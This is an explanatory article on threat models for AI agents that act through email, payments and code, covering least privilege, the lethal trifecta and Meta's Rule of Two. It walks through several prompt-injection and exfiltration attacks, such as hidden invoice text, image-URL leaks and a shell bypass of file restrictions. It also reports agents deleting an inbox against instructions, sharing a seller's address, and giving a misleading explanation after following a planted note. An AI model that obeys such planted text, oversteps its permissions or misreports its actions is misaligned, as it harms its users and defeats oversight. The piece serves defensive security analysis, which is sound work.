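# Threat models and autonomy levels for AI agents that act across email, payments and code

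## What an AI agent is and what a threat model describes

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page, sending an email, running a program or paying a shop. Researchers do not agree on where an ordinary chatbot ends and an agent begins. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference as one of degree. In that paper, a system is more agentic if it pursues more complex goals, copes with less predictable surroundings, makes and revises its own plans, and acts directly rather than advising a person.

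Their report came out of a workshop in May 2024, when agents mostly failed. The participants asked one to reserve a book at a library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. An agent that rarely finishes a task can do only limited damage. By late 2026 agents were shopping, answering mail and writing software for millions of people, and the damage they could do had become a practical concern.

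Security engineers approach such questions with a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom or what, where threats could enter, and what harm they could cause. To write one for an agent, it helps to know how the agent runs.

### How an agent works

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the model with tools, runs the actions that the model selects and applies limits to them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of December 2026, gives the example of catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. For a job like this, the harness first assembles a block of text containing the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and a list of tools with a description of each. The model reads the block and writes more text. If it writes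 a tool call, for example to search the mailbox for messages from the internet provider, the harness checks the call against any limits that apply, runs the search and adds the result to the block. The model then reads the longer block and writes its next step. It might open the latest bill, then the one before it, then search the web for other providers' prices. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or the harness stops it.

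Computing tasks follow the same cycle. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, VentureBeat quoted the company describing a model that opens a page, downloads a file, runs a command on it, and then looks at the output.

An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. It cannot make a payment without a payment tool or a browser that can reach a checkout page. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens by which outside services recognise the user. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's agents can now sign in to websites through a password manager. To the website, an agent signed in this way looks much like the account's owner. Memory carries notes from one session to the next, so the user does not have to explain everything again, but it also carries errors forward. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum,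 an industry body of AI developers, warns that an agent can go on acting on a corrupted memory long after the original source has gone.

The most important feature of the loop for security is that the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email end up in the same block of text. Developers label the source of each part and train models to rank the user's words above an outsider's, but a model's training doesn't guarantee that it will follow that ranking. Ordinary programs separate commands from data far more strictly.

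### Narrow assistants and general agents

A narrow assistant is an AI system limited to a few fixed actions. An email summariser reads messages and writes a digest for one reader. Code completion proposes the next few lines of a program, and the programmer keeps or deletes them. A dishonest email can still distort the digest, and a tired programmer can accept a line with a security hole, but in both cases a person decides whether to act on the output. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, whose poor recommendation a user can ignore, with an assistant that may have spent money or sent an email before anyone notices that it misunderstood.

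A general agent can act across many services and choose its own steps. OpenClaw, an open-source example released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and can manage an inbox and calendar, execute programs, browse the web and post in chat applications. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. At a developer's request, an OpenClaw agent built Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that had more than 1.5 million registered agents in under a week. That figure counts accounts, so it is a poor measure of how many people were behind them.

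The large companies followed in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and a quarter of them used it daily. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported from the company's earnings call that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. OpenAI announced its agents, called dots, on 29 September. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

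In a threat model, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the independent tool Cline belong with the general agents, although they look more specialised. They edit files, run commands and install other people's software, and a program that can run commands on a computer can often do whatever its owner can do there.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

Discussions of how "powerful" an agent is tend to conflate its capability, authority and autonomy. Capability is how well the model can do things such as read, plan and write code. Authority is what the agent's accounts, credentials and permissions allow it to do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding, approving or stepping in.

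Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent can read the invoice mailbox and make payments of up to $500, and it asks the bookkeeper before each payment. Switching to a stronger model raises the agent's capability but leaves its access, its payment limit and the approval step unchanged. If the firm keeps the old model but raises the limit to $50,000, the agent has more authority, and a single wrong payment can cost a hundred times as much. If the firm keeps the original model and limit but configures the harness to stop asking the bookkeeper, the agent's capability and authority stay the same, but the bookkeeper learns of a mistake from the bank statement, after the payment has been made.

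Commercial products already separate the three. Companies that deploy GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at their launch, can restrict it to approved websites and applications, and can also set rules for when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests on the model, compares Astra in the dots and Codex harnesses. Each harness had its own confirmation policy, the rules for when an agent must stop and ask the user. A safety result for a model therefore does not automatically hold for every product built on it.

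The properties can still affect one another. OpenAI reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. A model with that skill could gain access that nobody granted it, so its capability could expand its authority. Limits on autonomy can also be weaker than they appear. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox in bulk anyway. Krebs on Security reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was just more text for the model to read and did not change the agent's authority to delete mail.

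### The parts of a threat model and four sources of harm

For the invoice agent, a threat model might start by listing the firm's bank balance and its suppliers' details as the things to protect. One source of danger is a fraudster who can send email, the entry point is the invoice mailbox, and the harm is a payment to the fraudster's account. Writing this out shows what each defence covers. A better spam filter blocks some fraudulent emails but doesn't stop the model from misreading a decimal point, while the $500 limit caps the loss in both cases.

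Some developers use "threat model" more loosely. OpenAI tested an automated reviewer for dots against a list of "threat models" that includes disclosure of private data, destructive actions, unapproved spending, misuse of credentials and unauthorised messages. These are kinds of harm, which are only one part of a full threat model. Each can arise in several ways, and four sources account for most cases.

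An outsider may hijack the agent, usually through indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attacker needs no password because the agent is already signed in. A slower variant, memory poisoning, puts false or malicious notes in the agent's memory for it to act on in later sessions.

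An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It may misread a request, or it may overreach, taking an action beyond what the user authorised. Errors are more likely in longer tasks. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, and errors are independent and never corrected, an agent will complete a fifty-step task without error only about 60 per cent of the time. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this figure only illustrates how small error rates add up.

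The threat can also come from a user who means harm. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud division described a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Asking such a user to approve each action is useless because they would say yes, so the defences have to be in place at the AI provider or in the systems under attack. The Frontier Model Forum excludes this kind of offensive use from what it calls agent security, which is reasonable provided that someone else addresses it.

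Finally, a component may be compromised, such as a plug-in, a software package or an outside service that the agent calls. A compromised component can run malicious code, and any text it returns goes directly into the model's input.

An incident can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on whose threat model it appears in. The makers of Cline had set up an AI agent to sort problem reports about their product. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a certain package. The attacker then exploited several further flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw, with full access to the system, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. For Cline's makers this was a hijacking by an outsider, but for the developers who installed the update it was the compromise of a component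 they trusted.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

Many of these attacks follow a pattern older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had let the compiler write anywhere in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

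Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. The compiler worked as intended, and the operating system checked its permission correctly. The obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file outside the user's own area, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere, and a list of forbidden names would need revision whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, but no way to specify which authority should apply to a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves.

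Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", which here means unforgeable access tokens, not a model's skill. Each token identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user must supply a file's token to send output to it, so a user without the billing file's token cannot send output there by naming it.

An agent that reads a stranger's email while signed in to its owner's accounts is in the same position as the compiler, but its problem is harder. The compiler received the troublesome file name in a slot meant for file names, whereas an agent receives requests in free prose, mixed in with everything else, and the model has to infer whose wish each sentence expresses. Access tokens therefore solve less of the problem for agents than they did for compilers. They limit what a deceived agent can reach, but the agent may still use a token it legitimately holds for an attacker's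 purpose.

The principle of least privilege limits that reach by giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Tymshare's compiler needed to write to one file of its own but had permission for a whole directory. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an email agent process mail only from trusted senders, access only part of the inbox, or send mail only to approved recipients. The principle is easy to apply to a summariser, whose one task is known in advance. It is harder to apply to a general agent, which is appealing because the user doesn't have to say beforehand what it will need to do. One possible answer is to grant each permission only when a task needs it and withdraw it straight afterwards. The Forum still counts that among the open research problems, partly because much of what people want from agents is recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every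 day.

### Why reversibility matters

How bad a mistake is depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo it. A wrong calendar entry takes a minute to fix, and a deleted message may stay in a recovery folder for weeks. But once a recipient has read a confidential file, nobody can undo the disclosure. Payments fall in between, because a refund requires the user to notice in time and the seller or bank to agree.

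Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the action. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists, and a meeting moved by mistake can be moved back until its original start time. Speed therefore matters, because an agent can take many steps before a person notices the first bad one. OpenAI's grading of mistakes by dots partly reflects this. Its most severe class covers serious exposure of data, substantial loss, and broad, persistent effects on the outside world, while an unrequested edit to a shared document ranks as moderate.

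Designers can use the distinction to decide where an agent may run freely. Dots use read-only tools for the research they do unprompted in the background, as Keverenge notes, and users can add rules that require approval for particular actions. Read-only access leaves no changes to reverse, but it can still lead to permanent harm. An attacker can trick an agent into opening a web address that contains private data, which the server receives with the request.

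## How the risk grows when one agent can use email, payments and code

One of OpenAI's dots can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. To do all three, it needs access to email, a way to pay and the ability to run code. Each of these brings its own risks, and an agent that has them all can use them together in ways that three separate agents could not.

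### Email

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so if an agent reads the inbox, strangers can send text to the model whenever they like, at almost no cost.

The inbox is also a way into other accounts. Many online services let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and some also email login codes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines a message that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password reset emails to an outside address and then delete them from the inbox. The owner may notice nothing until a login fails. The attacker can take over accounts that the owner never connected to the agent, so a list of connected applications understates the agent's authority.

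Agents also tend to get access to more of a mailbox than they need. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how the software connecting an agent to a mail service can open an entire mailbox when the task concerns one thread. An agent set up to track parcel deliveries may then also be able to read password reset links.

### Payments

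Money that reaches the wrong account is hard to recover. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions before they run, puts financial transfers in the same irreversible class as sent emails. That is slightly too strict for refundable payments, but a fraudster can ask for a payment method that is hard to reverse. Stolen money is also easier to profit from than stolen data, for which a thief must find a use or a buyer.

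Payments can also create obligations. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that invoice processing can continue. The company may allow payments of that size to that vendor, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A spending cap would not catch this, because the amount is within the limit.

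### Code

A payment tool does one thing, but an agent that can run code can write whatever other tools it needs. Developers therefore can't use a list of permitted tools to determine which actions are possible.

Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a case from November 2025 involving Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The security firm PromptArmor planted instructions in a web page to make the agent collect access keys from the user's files. Google had blocked Antigravity's file-reading tools from opening the file that contained the keys, so the model used the command line, where the restriction did not apply.

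OpenAI warns that a shell, a program that passes typed commands to the operating system, can bypass higher-level controls if it has unrestricted network access. Removing an agent's email tool adds little protection if the agent can still write code that posts the same text to a website. Code can also keep running after the agent has finished, so an error in a nightly program, unlike a single wrong payment, takes effect every time the program runs.

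### Counting the routes through an agent

Counting routes gives a rough picture of how access combines. A route starts at an input that outsiders can influence, passes through a store of private data and ends at an outward action, which sends something out or changes something outside the agent. The number of routes is the number of inputs times the number of stores times the number of outward actions.

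An email summariser with one input, one private store and no outward action has 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 routes. A general agent that can use email, payments and code might have the following inputs, stores and actions.

| Channel | Inputs outsiders can influence | Private stores | Outward actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Incoming messages | The mailbox | Send a message |
| Payments | Shop and invoice pages | Account and card records | Make a payment |
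| Code | Downloaded software packages | Source code and access keys | Send a web request; change a live program |

A single agent with all the access in the table can combine any input with any store and any action, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 routes. For instance, text in a downloaded package could lead the agent to search the mailbox and put what it finds into a web request. If the developer removes web requests, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes remain. If the firm instead gives each row of the table to a separate agent that cannot communicate with the others, the agents have 1, 1 and 2 routes, or 4 in total, so the other 32 exist only because one agent has all the access.

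This counts routes and does not estimate probability. An agent with 36 routes is not nine times as likely to cause harm as one with 4, because some routes are much easier to exploit than others and many share a weakness. One defence could therefore close most of them, or one flaw could open them all. The total also depends on how finely the designer divides things, since a mailbox could count as one store or as forty folders. The count is most useful for showing that removing one item reduces the total, while emptying a whole column brings it to zero.

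It is hard to remove every way an agent can send data out. Willison points out that an agent can do so by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click. A summariser therefore has an outward action if its display loads remote images. In May 2026 researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening a message sent a request, with data in it, to the outside server. Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a list of approved domains, but the list included Anthropic's own. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that an injected instruction could make the agent upload files there, into the attacker's account. Willison collects many such cases.

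### The lethal trifecta

The best-known version of this reasoning is Willison's 2025 post on the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in ways that could leak data. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker, because language models cannot reliably separate legitimate instructions from an attacker's.

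By June 2025, researchers had reported attacks of this kind on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and many others. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but the models remained vulnerable to injected instructions. This fix works when one company controls the whole product, but users were beginning to combine tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. One tool might read private files, another might fetch web pages and a third might post messages, and nobody would have designed or checked the combination.

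Willison therefore advised users to avoid combining all three. He distrusted products that promise to detect most attacks, saying that 95 per cent is a failing grade in web security. If a filter stops 95 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

The large developers have since tried both approaches. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Malicious instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but the model has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. OpenAI's head of security recommended the setting for people at elevated risk and acknowledged that it makes ChatGPT less useful. Anthropic focused on resisting the attack itself. In August it reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three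 of its models in Claude Code's auto mode, where a system, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He thought auto mode might miss an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as a routine step before testing.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for designers. It lists three properties:

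- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a record or an account balance. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty input, the agent should not act autonomously and needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

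Meta applies the rule to Email-Bot, an imaginary mail assistant that faces the same attack as the email agent in the Frontier Model Forum's example. Two of the remedies are also the same. Accepting mail only from trusted senders removes A, and writing only to trusted recipients restricts C. Having a person check each draft would also restrict C. Removing B would mean running Email-Bot without real data, for example in a test environment, so it couldn't answer a user's own mail. An agent can also change which of A, B and C it has partway through a session. For example, it might research a question on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems.

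The two sets of conditions differ because the trifecta concerns only data theft. Meta's second property covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third covers changing state as well as communicating externally. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can edit a firm's billing database but cannot send anything outside the firm. It lacks the full trifecta, but it has all three of Meta's properties, and a hostile email could lead it to erase every unpaid bill. In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, Willison (2025) praised Meta's rule for covering such cases.

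Willison soon objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between any two as "safe", but he pointed out that an agent with A and C could follow a stranger's instructions and make harmful changes without access to any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

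Ayzenberg's answer holds for the user's own property, though partly by definition, because any system in which an agent could do the user serious damage counts as sensitive. A payment account is sensitive in this sense, so an agent that reads strangers' invoices and pays them has all three properties even if it cannot open any private documents. The route count above would give that agent 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, which is misleading, so a designer who uses the count should add sensitive systems to the column of private stores. Ayzenberg's answer is weaker for harm to other people. An agent with open internet access but no access to the user's accounts can still follow instructions on a web page to send spam or flood a website with requests.

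The other pairs also carry risks. An agent with only A and B cannot pay anyone, but it can pass on a forged account number to a person who then makes the payment. Strangers cannot influence an agent with only B and C, but it can still delete the wrong records by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a harmful action without thinking. So the objection is correct, and the rule is best treated as a minimum for limiting the damage from prompt injection.

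Many tasks that people want an agent to do require all three properties. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Meta's agent, Muse, to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. According to screenshots he posted, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared his address and arranged a pickup, and he did not realise that anyone was coming. Muse was reading a stranger's messages, held private information and could send replies, a combination that calls for supervision under the Rule of Two. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on an authorisation the seller had already given.

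### A forged supplier email

Suppose the small firm from the earlier example now lets the agent that handles its supplier invoices pay bills of up to $500 without asking. The agent also maintains the billing script, a short program that pays the firm's recurring bills each month.

A fraudster emails the firm, posing as its cleaning company. The fraudster claims that the company has changed banks, attaches a corrected invoice for $450 and asks the firm to update its systems. The agent replaces the invoice on file with the new one, which lists the fraudster's account number, and pays it. Because of the request to update systems, the agent also replaces the old account number in the billing script. The script then pays the fraudster $450 every month, without another email or any involvement by the model. After twelve payments the firm has lost $5,400, and no single payment has exceeded the limit.

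An email summariser could have repeated the false account number, and a drafting assistant could have prepared the changed invoice, but neither of these narrow assistants could have made the payment or altered the script. A person would have had to do both, and might have called the cleaning company first.

OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent process an invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, and can ask someone if a detail seems unusual. Conventional software stops when the invoice falls outside its rules, such as when the account numbers do not match. The agent can also read related correspondence and adapt when information is missing. That flexibility is useful when a supplier really has changed banks, but here it allows the agent to accept the forged email as an explanation for the mismatch. Employees fall for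 forged invoices too, but few would also rewrite the payment software because of the same email.

Each action in the example was within the agent's permissions. Errico calls it "compositional risk" when every action follows the rules but the sequence breaks them. The usual illustration is an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email. In the supplier case no confidential data leaves the firm, so a system that monitors only for leaks would miss the problem. Tallam describes a closer match, "workflow integrity loss", in which permitted changes to a company's records and systems turn an authorised business process into a different one.

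Requiring the bookkeeper to approve every payment the agent makes would stop the first $450 payment but not necessarily the later ones. If nobody reviews changes to the script, it will pay the fraudster at the end of the month without approval, because the rule applies only when the agent uses its payment tool. Tallam recommends requiring approval for the underlying power, here the power to move money, however the agent tries to use it. A related measure in OpenAI's guide is the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the firm's agent, that is an open-ended series of payments, which is not apparent from the $500 limit or the approval rule alone.

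### Memory, unattended work and identical copies

General agents have wider access than narrow assistants, and many also keep notes between sessions, so a malicious instruction planted in those notes can cause harm much later. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, points out that such a dormant instruction can get past safety filters that examine only the current step.

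Memory also weakens the Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time. Suppose the invoice agent reads the forged email in a session where it cannot make payments, and saves a note that the cleaning company has a new account. The next day, in a session where it cannot receive outside email, it reads the note and makes the payment. Neither session has all three properties, but together they do. To prevent this, the designer has to treat notes from the first session as untrustworthy input in the second, even though the agent wrote them.

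Agents can also work while their users are away. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its agents, called dots, as working towards a user's goals "24/7". OpenAI says that dots inside the company start investigating a software bug as soon as it appears in the office chat. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. In an example from OpenAI, a dot spots a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier and begins a refund request after the user agrees. In the invoice and refund examples, the agent finds the task itself, but a person still approves the step that affects someone else.

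With an ordinary chatbot, an attacker usually has to wait for the user to ask about the poisoned page or email. An agent that checks messages by itself removes that delay, so the attacker can write late on a Friday night, when the user is away. According to Tallam, an agent's action in a company system takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. At one action every five seconds, an agent could take nearly 6,000 actions while the user sleeps for eight hours. Requiring approval for each consequential action avoids some of this risk, but the work then stops until the user wakes up. Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into its rule for this reason.

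The last difference is that a popular agent runs as a very large number of nearly identical copies. OpenAI's dots all ran on the same model at launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Each dot has its own cloud computer, which helps confine damage to one user, but a message that deceives one dot has a good chance of deceiving others. An attacker can open an account, try different wordings on their own agent until one works, and then send that wording to thousands of people. Human employees are harder to attack this way because a fraudster cannot rehearse on a copy of the person. A message that works on one agent may still fail on another, because users connect different applications and set different rules.

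A hijacked agent can also pass the attack to other agents. If it emails its owner's contacts, the message comes from an address that their agents may have on a list of trusted senders, which would defeat the first of Meta's protections for Email-Bot. Zhang and colleagues describe this spread as viral infection and argue that fixing agents one at a time cannot stop it. A central provider, however, can watch for new attacks across all its users and update every copy of its agent at once. This should leave a successful attack only a short time to work, as Willison noted of OpenAI's browser agent in 2025, but it does not protect the people the attack reaches first.

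## Attacks hidden in the messages, pages and files an agent reads

To carry out an indirect prompt injection, an attacker only needs somewhere to put text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page, a customer record or the documentation of a software package.

### From planted text to tool call

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary of recent mail, the harness fetches the messages and adds them, including the attacker's, to the model's input. The model follows the attacker's instructions as well as the user's request. It collects material from dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, and writes it into the web address of an image. When the application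 tries to display the image, it sends the address, with the data in it, to a Google Form that the attacker controls. Superhuman's developers had restricted the sites from which the application could load images, but they allowed docs.google.com, and Google Forms stores data sent in a web address. The company has since fixed the flaw.

If it had more tools, the model could instead write a tool call that sends an email or makes a payment. The harness would check that the call was well formed and that the agent had permission to make it, and the call would pass because the agent is allowed to use its owner's accounts. A tool call does not record which sentence of the input led the model to write it.

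Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page from a company that sells email protection, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Even the labels that show where each part of the input came from are tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model processes them in the same calculation as a stranger's email, and no other part of the software enforces them.

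Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because users want their agents to act on some of the requests in their mail. An agent told to deal with the inbox should probably send last month's sales figures to a colleague who asks for them, but it should not send them to a stranger who writes the same sentence. The agent has to judge what its user would want, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

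The security company Reco saw this happen when it tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a Salesforce agent for managing customer records. The testers planted a fake internal note in one record. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told the model to treat such fields as passive data, never follow instructions in them and flag any it found. The model still looked up an unrelated company's sales records, explaining that it was checking for an existing deal so that the user would not interfere with it. The lookup alone would do little harm, but a user who read the explanation would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

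The weakness dates back to the first chatbots that could search the web. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that instructions in outside material could hijack a model without the user's knowledge. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues used a test called AgentDojo to extend the finding to agents with email and calendar tools.

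### Invoice fraud aimed at people and agents

On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security observed a set of fraudulent invoices aimed at both people and AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails went mostly to financial controllers and demanded about $88,000 on behalf of a real cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the target firm's chief executive or co-founder, invented an earlier exchange of messages and offered a 10 per cent discount that would soon expire. Any experienced controller would know this kind of fraud, but the emails also contained text that mail programs do not display. It told any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its attached invoice to an accounts-payable address at the target firm.

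The instruction did not ask the agent to pay anyone or send anything outside the company. But a forwarded invoice would reach accounts payable from the controller's mailbox, and a clerk or an automated system might treat it as approved. The attacker would be using the controller's authority within the firm, much as the Tymshare user used the compiler's permission to write files.

Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some responses did not mention the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not report any forwarded invoice or payment, so the case is evidence of what criminals are attempting but not of how often they succeed.

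Attempts to hijack agents may still be a small part of the injection in circulation. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing were meant to persuade AI security filters that a malicious email was harmless. Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that used invisible characters, also to get past filters. The number of emails with invisible text is therefore a poor measure of attempts to hijack agents. However, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that by October the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

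Removing invisible characters from an email before the model reads it is a sensible precaution, but attacks can work without them. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reported an attack that relied on a visible, made-up conversation.

### Ordinary phishing

An email can also deceive an agent without giving it any instructions. Litvak tested this with 2,000 emails written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, half phishing and half legitimate. Each phishing email contained a real malicious link from a public list. Eleven models judged every email under ten system prompts, deciding each time whether to proceed with the link or block it, for a total of 220,000 judgements.

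The results depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1 per cent of the phishing emails under a prompt that put security first, and 97 per cent under one that described it as an efficient assistant. On average across all eleven models, the security-first prompt let through 7 per cent of phishing emails but blocked 57 per cent of legitimate ones, which is too many for an assistant in everyday use.

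Litvak then wrote prompts that told the models to check whether the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, matched the domain in the link. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7 per cent of phishing emails and only 3.8 per cent of legitimate ones. But an attacker can register a domain and use it for both the address and the link. With the same prompt, the model blocked only 30.1 per cent of the 73 phishing emails with matching domains. It also blocked 72 of 100 additional legitimate emails whose links led to another domain, as links to shared documents often do.

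The 97 per cent figure is not a forecast for current agents, because Litvak chose fast, inexpensive models, many of which have since been replaced, and asked them for a verdict instead of letting them run a mailbox. The failure with matching domains is more likely to last. The models followed their instructions correctly, but the attacker controlled the fact they had been told to check. Training a model to ignore commands in email does not solve this, because a false statement about a bank account is not a command. Litvak suggests giving agents outside evidence, such as the age of a domain. In the earlier example of the forged supplier email, that evidence could come from calling the cleaning company on a number the firm already had.

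### Web pages that ask for payment

An attacker can plant text on a web page and wait for agents to read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Cryptocurrency suits this purpose because usually no bank or card company can reverse the transfer. An agent could read such an instruction while researching something unrelated.

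In April, researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, had already published ten injections they found on live websites. PowerDMARC, which sells email security, reports that one was a payment fraud aimed at agents with access to payment services. Others tried to steal access keys or to run commands through developers' tools. Such injections are evidence that someone is trying to rob agents, but not that any agent has paid.

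Payments are difficult for a model trained to be suspicious of requests from web pages, because legitimate checkout pages also request payment. An attacker may only need to change the payee, the amount or the item, and the agent can notice the change only if it keeps track of what the user agreed to buy.

### Packages, repositories and plug-ins

Coding agents read a lot of text written by outsiders, including bug reports, comments in source files, package documentation and error messages. The Cline attack began with a bug report and then exploited other flaws. In this common combination, the planted text gets the model to use a tool, and a conventional software flaw then lets the tool do something its makers never intended.

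The security blog Hive Security lists other examples. Anthropic's connector for Git, which many programmers use to track changes to their code, shipped with three flaws that an attacker could exploit through injection. In Cursor, a popular code editor, an injection could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. Developers can fix these bugs as they would any other software bug, which makes an injection less damaging even when the model still follows it.

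OpenClaw's plug-ins, called skills, pose a different problem because they consist largely of written instructions that the user installs for the agent to follow. Sublime Security reports that researchers have found both vulnerable skills and malicious uses of skills. Training a model to distrust strangers' text does little to protect against a malicious skill, because the user has vouched for it by installing it. The defence has to come when someone decides whether to install the skill, or later, through limits on what the agent can do with it.

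### How often attacks succeed in tests

OpenAI measures resistance to attack with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI reports that in a trial against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, succeeded in 13 per cent. OpenAI has since trained its models to resist GPT-Red's attacks and still complete legitimate tasks.

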